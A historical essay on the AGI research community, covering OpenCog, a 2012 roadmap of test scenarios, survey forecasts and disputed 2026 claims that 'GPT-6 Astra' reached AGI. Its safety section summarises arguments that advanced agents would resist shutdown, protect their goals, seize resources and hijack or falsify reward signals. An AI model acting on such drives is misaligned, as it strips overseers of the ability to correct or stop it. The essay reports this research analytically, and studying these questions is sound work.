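The case for combining so many methods rests on what Goertzel calls "cognitive synergy". Wang and Goertzel explain it in their *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI as several processes actively helping one another to solve a problem. For example, if logical inference stalls for lack of a useful concept, the evolutionary learner might supply one. They describe synergy as a hypothesis, and a convincing test would have to show that the combined system can do things its components cannot do separately.

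The published demonstrations were much more modest. In an experiment reported in the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, Ari Heljakka, Goertzel and colleagues used PLN within Novamente, OpenCog's commercial forerunner, to control an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent learned through rewards to play "fetch", bringing an object back to its teacher. At AGI-08, Goertzel's team described a method for teaching tricks to virtual animals in the online world Second Life. The teacher demonstrates a trick, rewards good attempts and corrects bad ones.

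The fetch experiment showed that a logic engine could learn a simple physical behaviour, a task for which few people would have chosen logic. But fetch is a short sequence of actions with a clear reward at the end, and many narrower methods can learn such tasks. John Laird and Robert Wray had pointed out in 2010 that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the rest. The experiment could not show whether OpenCog could be extended from fetch to general intelligence.

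### A roadmap without a yardstick

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work on this problem. Their meeting led to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* by Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), published in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. Its twelve authors, who included Goertzel, complained that nearly every project with a physical or simulated body had used its own incompatible set-up, which other groups usually could not reproduce. They took their end goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders: a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs.

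They laid out the route as a map of child development. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from infancy to abstract reasoning, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them. On this map they placed scenarios, each consisting of an environment and the tasks to be done in it:

- **Video games.** A system learns many games, including ones its developers have never seen, from the picture, sound and score alone.
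- **Preschool.** A robot or a virtual agent plays with blocks and balls and talks with its teachers.
- **Reading.** A system works through the school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests.
- **Stories and scenes.** A system turns a story into a film sequence, or describes a film in words.
- **School.** A virtual student joins a real high-school class, where its classmates also judge how well it gets on with them.
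- **The Wozniak test.** A robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, had doubted that any robot ever would.

The article mentions seven scenarios but describes only these six, possibly because the authors counted the robot and virtual preschools separately. They deliberately left the order of skills open. Some groups wanted to begin with perception and movement and others with language and logic, and a fixed order would have favoured some groups over others.

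Each scenario would include tasks from 14 areas of competence. In one preschool task, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Adams and colleagues suggested that success on tasks covering half of the competencies, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of "very substantial progress", and that 90% would mean the builders were close to their goal. But they gave no reason to think that the competencies are equally difficult, and the last tenth could easily be harder than all the rest. They also saw that a developer might cheat by writing a separate program for each task and adding a switch to choose between them. Tasks that require learning make this harder but do not rule it out.

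They conceded that their scheme offered no obvious way to measure progress precisely. Goertzel reached a similar view two years later. He thought it fairly easy to say what would count as reaching human level, such as a robot that graduates from university, but found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". This was a problem for the field because all its systems fell short of human level. Without an agreed measure, each group could go on judging its work by its own theory of intelligence.

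### Safety and the pace of research

Omohundro's AGI-08 workshop paper, "The Basic AI Drives", is probably the best-known safety paper from these conferences. He asks what a sufficiently advanced system would do to pursue an apparently harmless goal, such as playing good chess.

A chess robot of this kind would play better with better software, so it has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent, since an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can waste resources switching between them endlessly. If its goal changed to writing poetry, it would play less chess, which is a bad result by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal from change. It should also avoid tampering with its own record of wins, because a false record wouldn't improve its chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More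 computing power, energy and money would all help it play, which gives it a reason to acquire them, even from people who want them for something else.

The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess, and the robot needs no malice or built-in survival instinct. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because he expects them to appear unless designers counteract them. The argument assumes that the system can model itself as part of the world and chooses actions by their effects on a stable goal. An ordinary chess program doesn't resist being switched off because its model covers only the board. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the kind of broad, goal-directed system that many people at the conference hoped to build.

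Two papers at AGI-11 examined agents' goals. In "Learning What to Value", Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward would pursue the reward signal instead of what its designers wanted, and he proposed agents that learn which values to pursue. In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents that could falsify their observations, and concluded that a reward-maximiser would do so but an agent that sought knowledge would not. Theorists are still working on alternatives to reward. "Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2025) works out when AIXI can pursue other goals and still have a best course of action.

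Wang drew a different lesson, which he set out in a dialogue he published in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to get ahead of capability research. Wang agreed that safety mattered but thought people knew too little about AGI to solve the problem in advance. He also expected an adaptive system's behaviour to depend heavily on its experience, so its makers would have to educate it much as parents educate a child, and could not guarantee its conduct by proving something about its initial design. In 2026 he still held that solving the open problems requires faster AGI research.

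He is right that it is hard to make a machine safe without knowing how it works, and a proof about AIXI may reveal little about NARS. But this is a reason to study safety and capability together, not necessarily to speed up both. Speeding up the whole field also means that the safety problems must be solved sooner. Education would be difficult too if Omohundro is right about goals, because a system that had come to protect its goals would resist further correction. Its teachers would have to succeed before it reached that point.

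## Standing among AI researchers, before and after deep learning

The organisers of the AGI conferences have generally described themselves as outsiders. Wang says they set up their own meetings and journal because mainstream AI did not widely accept their view of intelligence at the time. In early 2007 Goertzel estimated that at least 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference would be interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He called this progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the subject. In 2012 he and Wang still described the field as the work of "a small but nontrivial set of researchers" outside the mainstream.

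Shane Legg has similar memories. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that he still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. People who held a view before it became popular often enjoy remembering how few others agreed with them, so these recollections need to be checked against other sources.

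AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, however, cooperated with AGI-08 and sponsored five of the next six conferences. It had also let Wang present his views before the AGI community had its own conference. At an AAAI symposium in spring 2006, he said in *Artificial Intelligence* (Wang 2006) that mainstream AI research "is not what it should be". Most of it dealt with single domains, he said, and much of it ignored adaptation. Ronald Brachman had also complained that the field had fragmented. The theme of his 2005 AAAI presidential address was AI as "more than the sum of its parts", and Wang and Goertzel later cited him for support.

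The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mentioned AGI briefly in its third edition (2010). Russell and Norvig called it a subfield that looks for a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment, a description that fits AIXI much better than LIDA or NARS. In the same edition they praised AI for adopting the scientific method, with researchers now building on existing theories, relying on theorems or hard experimental evidence, and working on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson quoted that passage in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* (2014) as evidence that the field had retreated into ordinary computer science. The standards Russell and Norvig described may also help explain the AGI community's position, because many papers at the early AGI conferences described unfinished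 designs and were weak by those standards, whatever one thought of the goal.

Some eminent researchers spoke at the conferences. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), gave a keynote in 2010 called "Toward Learning Human-level Predictive Knowledge". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave one in 2014 on "Deep Learning for AI". Both have since won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their talks are weak evidence that they endorsed the community's work, since accepting an invitation takes little commitment and Bengio's title suggests that he came to present his own field. AAAI's involvement is also weak evidence, since it may have contributed little more than its name. The community was marginal in its size and in where it published, but the leaders of the profession didn't shun it.

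### Four objections and the replies

Wang and Goertzel's eight replies to critics, in the volume from the 2006 workshop, show what they thought divided them from their colleagues. Four of the objections concern whether AGI made sense as a separate research programme, and these are easier to judge after twenty years of further work.

In psychology, the claim that there is no general intelligence is part of a dispute about the *g* factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that summarises this tendency. Psychologists disagree about whether it corresponds to anything real in the mind. Serpico and Frixione (2018) report in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research* that Wang and Goertzel dismissed any connection between *g* and AGI research. Serpico and Frixione think this was too quick, because many AGI projects take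 inspiration from human psychology.

Wang and Goertzel were right on the main point. The *g* factor describes differences between people. A thousand identical machines would all get the same scores, so they would have no *g* factor, even if each could learn almost anything. But the community was partly to blame for the confusion, since Goertzel had liked the name "AGI" partly because it echoed *g*.

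Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has more recently made a different objection. According to The Decoder, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had made a category error. LeCun is right that people are specialised. They can't navigate by echoes as bats do, for instance, but they did learn enough about echoes to build sonar. Wang and Goertzel claimed only that a general system has the *potential* to solve problems in any domain, given the right experience, and human specialisation doesn't refute that. LeCun's point is a better argument against measuring generality by human performance.

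At the AAAI symposium, Wang conceded most of the objection that special-purpose systems work better, agreeing that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always specific to that problem. But he argued that a system equipped only with such solutions fails on new problems, even ones that resemble old ones. He also argued that researchers could not extract general principles from a collection of special solutions, however large, because in each solution the principles are mixed with tricks that work only in that domain.

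He compared a general system to a pair of hands. For any given job, someone can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but a set of tools cannot replace the hands that use them. He therefore proposed a general-purpose core that would choose a tool, run it, monitor the process and check the result, and would attempt the problem itself when no tool was suitable. The system would gain expertise by learning, as a child does in growing up to be a specialist.

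The objectors were right about most commercial uses in 2006, and dedicated chess programs still beat general ones. But today's AI agents work much as Wang described in his reply, with a general model that calls on search engines, calculators and other programs. That model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of data and is nothing like NARS, so the agents' success isn't evidence for Wang's own design.

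Many AI researchers thought they were already working on general intelligence by studying abilities such as vision, language and planning separately. Wang and Goertzel replied that combining special-purpose systems could not produce a general one, and that AGI and mainstream AI each had problems the other did not. For example, someone building a speech recogniser rarely has to consider how a whole system should divide limited time among competing goals.

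Each side was partly right. The systems that companies now call AGI, or nearly AGI, are not bundles of narrow programs, which supports Wang and Goertzel. But the techniques behind these systems came from machine learning, a mainstream subfield, and from people who had mostly worked on narrow tasks such as recognising images and translating sentences. In 2014 Wang and colleagues argued that learning by a fixed, repeatable algorithm could never produce the continuous, open-ended learning that people show. Large language models learn by such an algorithm, and most stop changing their parameters once training ends. The limitation that Wang and colleagues described is therefore still real, but their criticism turned out to be a poor guide to what those methods would achieve.

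The AGI community answered the objection that it was too early to work on AGI by arguing that researchers could already attack the problem directly instead of postponing it indefinitely. In his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that the field had "a sufficiently rich intellectual toolkit" for serious attempts at design, and he was confident that another volume two or three years later would show dramatic advances. Pennachin and Goertzel had been more cautious in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, where they admitted that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful yet".

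The objection was correct as a forecast about the designs available at the time. None of them grew into a general system in the following decade, and nobody in 2006 had the computing power to train the networks that later proved so capable. It was worse as advice, because people didn't need powerful computers to define intelligence or debate the goals of advanced systems, and the community's early start gave them more time to examine these questions.

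### What the two groups expected

Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, tested whether mainstream researchers thought AGI was centuries away, a belief that would have been enough to explain the AGI community's isolation. Their survey, carried out in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups separately. One group was the participants in AGI-12 and a companion meeting on the impacts of AGI, both held in Oxford in December 2012, and 72 of the 111 people replied. Another was the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. The other two were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and members of the Greek AI association.

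Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it existed, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The table gives the median answers.

| Chance that it exists | AGI conference participants | Most cited AI authors |
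|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2065 | 2070 |

The AGI participants were more optimistic at every level, but only by two to ten years, a small gap given that individual experts differ by many decades. The groups seem to have differed more about what would come next. The cited authors gave a median 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within the following 30 years, compared with a median of 75% for all four groups together.

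Only 29 of the hundred cited authors responded, which weakens the comparison. Those who found the question silly probably didn't answer, so the 29 probably resembled the AGI participants more than the whole hundred did. Even so, a fair number of leading researchers privately expected human-level machines within a few decades. This agrees with Goertzel's impression at the 2006 workshop that academics were more interested in the subject than they liked to admit. The AGI community differed in that its members put the goal in the titles of their papers.

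### From a small community's name to a company goal

By 2011 Goertzel thought the mood had changed. In his account of AGI-11, quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that participants had noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than at earlier meetings and more of a sense of "normal science". He said they now saw AGI as an obviously important and feasible research area, if still a little "cutting-edge". The setting must have helped, since Google hosted the conference and Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the textbook, joined in the opening remarks. Goertzel was describing the feelings of people who had chosen to come, so his report is better evidence of the community's confidence than of its reputation elsewhere.

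Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off the following year. Its early successes were in narrow tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. A language model, by contrast, has to learn grammar, a great many facts and some ability to follow an argument in order to predict the next piece of a text well. It can then translate, summarise or write computer code without a separate design for each task. Researchers also found that larger models trained on more text improved across many tasks. A company could now pursue generality by spending more on one system, whereas Goertzel's team could not have worked out how to make the parts of OpenCog work together just by spending more.

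Some companies adopted AGI as a goal before they had a method for achieving it. DeepMind had the most direct link to the AGI community, through Legg. OpenAI, founded in 2015, committed in its 2018 charter to making sure that AGI benefits everyone. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is close to Nils Nilsson's earlier proposal to test machines on human jobs, and very different from Wang's "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

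By 2024 the term AGI was common in business, government and the press, but its meaning was still "hotly debated" among AI researchers, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024). The opening of her article, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, notes that AGI appeared prominently in the UK government's national AI strategy and that Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4. A year later, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all forecasting AGI, or something like it, within a couple of years, and attributed this partly to a wish to attract investors.

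In 2006, Wang had asked his colleagues to give up their many specific goals for a single general one. By 2025, the term "AGI" had become so central that some researchers wanted the field to move away from it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI makes it harder to set useful goals and to separate hype from reality, and that the field should instead pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals.

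In the 2007 talk, Goertzel had predicted a renaissance of research on AGI or human-level intelligence "within the next 5 to 15 years, to be conservative". He said it would take only one exciting announcement of a moderate breakthrough, after which "people will jump all over it". His window ran from 2012 to 2022. Deep learning took off at the start of it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in its last weeks, which brought about the rush he had described. The forecast was easier to get right because the window was ten years long and "renaissance" is a loose term, but few people in AI would have made it in 2007. He was much less successful at predicting whose work would cause the excitement.

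Wang complains in the February 2026 revision of his introduction to the field that, under the influence of the media and large companies, many people treat AGI and large language models as the same thing and are unaware of other interpretations or approaches. He still includes ChatGPT in his list of representative AGI projects, along with NARS, AIXI and Cyc, and groups it with the Turing test as an attempt to reproduce human *behaviour*. He has a good historical case, since researchers were publishing on AGI for more than a decade before ChatGPT. But the AGI community never agreed on its own definition, so it could not hold the companies to one.

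### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI "has already been achieved". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that recent research papers contradicted this claim and proposed new ways to measure AGI. Huang repeated the claim on 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, writing that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web (2026) observed that he was replying to the head of the company that had built the data centre. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

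Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus judges AGI by ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and some of the tasks seem to require more than human ability. But the two men wrote the list at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra.

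The AGI Society published its own assessment, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, on 10 September 2026. Neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, test or threshold, so the Society compared Astra's published results, from OpenAI and outside evaluators, with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

The most informative comparison is with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system gets no verbal instructions and has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, measured Astra's score at 62.7% on its standard set-up. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. Because the two scores differ so much, any claim of AGI has to specify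 the set-up around the model as well as the model itself. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

Astra's other results were uneven:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work at a command line | 57.9% |
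| AutomationBench | automating office work | 41.4% |

At about the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treated this as evidence of what OpenAI could build, but not as something Astra had achieved alone. It was less strict about separating systems for the Turing test, where its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

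Many of the older proposed tests require a robot or a long stay in the human world. They include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which also appears in the 2012 roadmap, and a test in which a robot enrols as a student. The Society acknowledged that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

The Society's central finding was that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its own directors would choose different tests. Judging Astra by OpenAI's definition means seeing how many jobs it can do. Wang would want to know how much it keeps learning from experience after training. Nobody could calculate its score on Hutter's measure.
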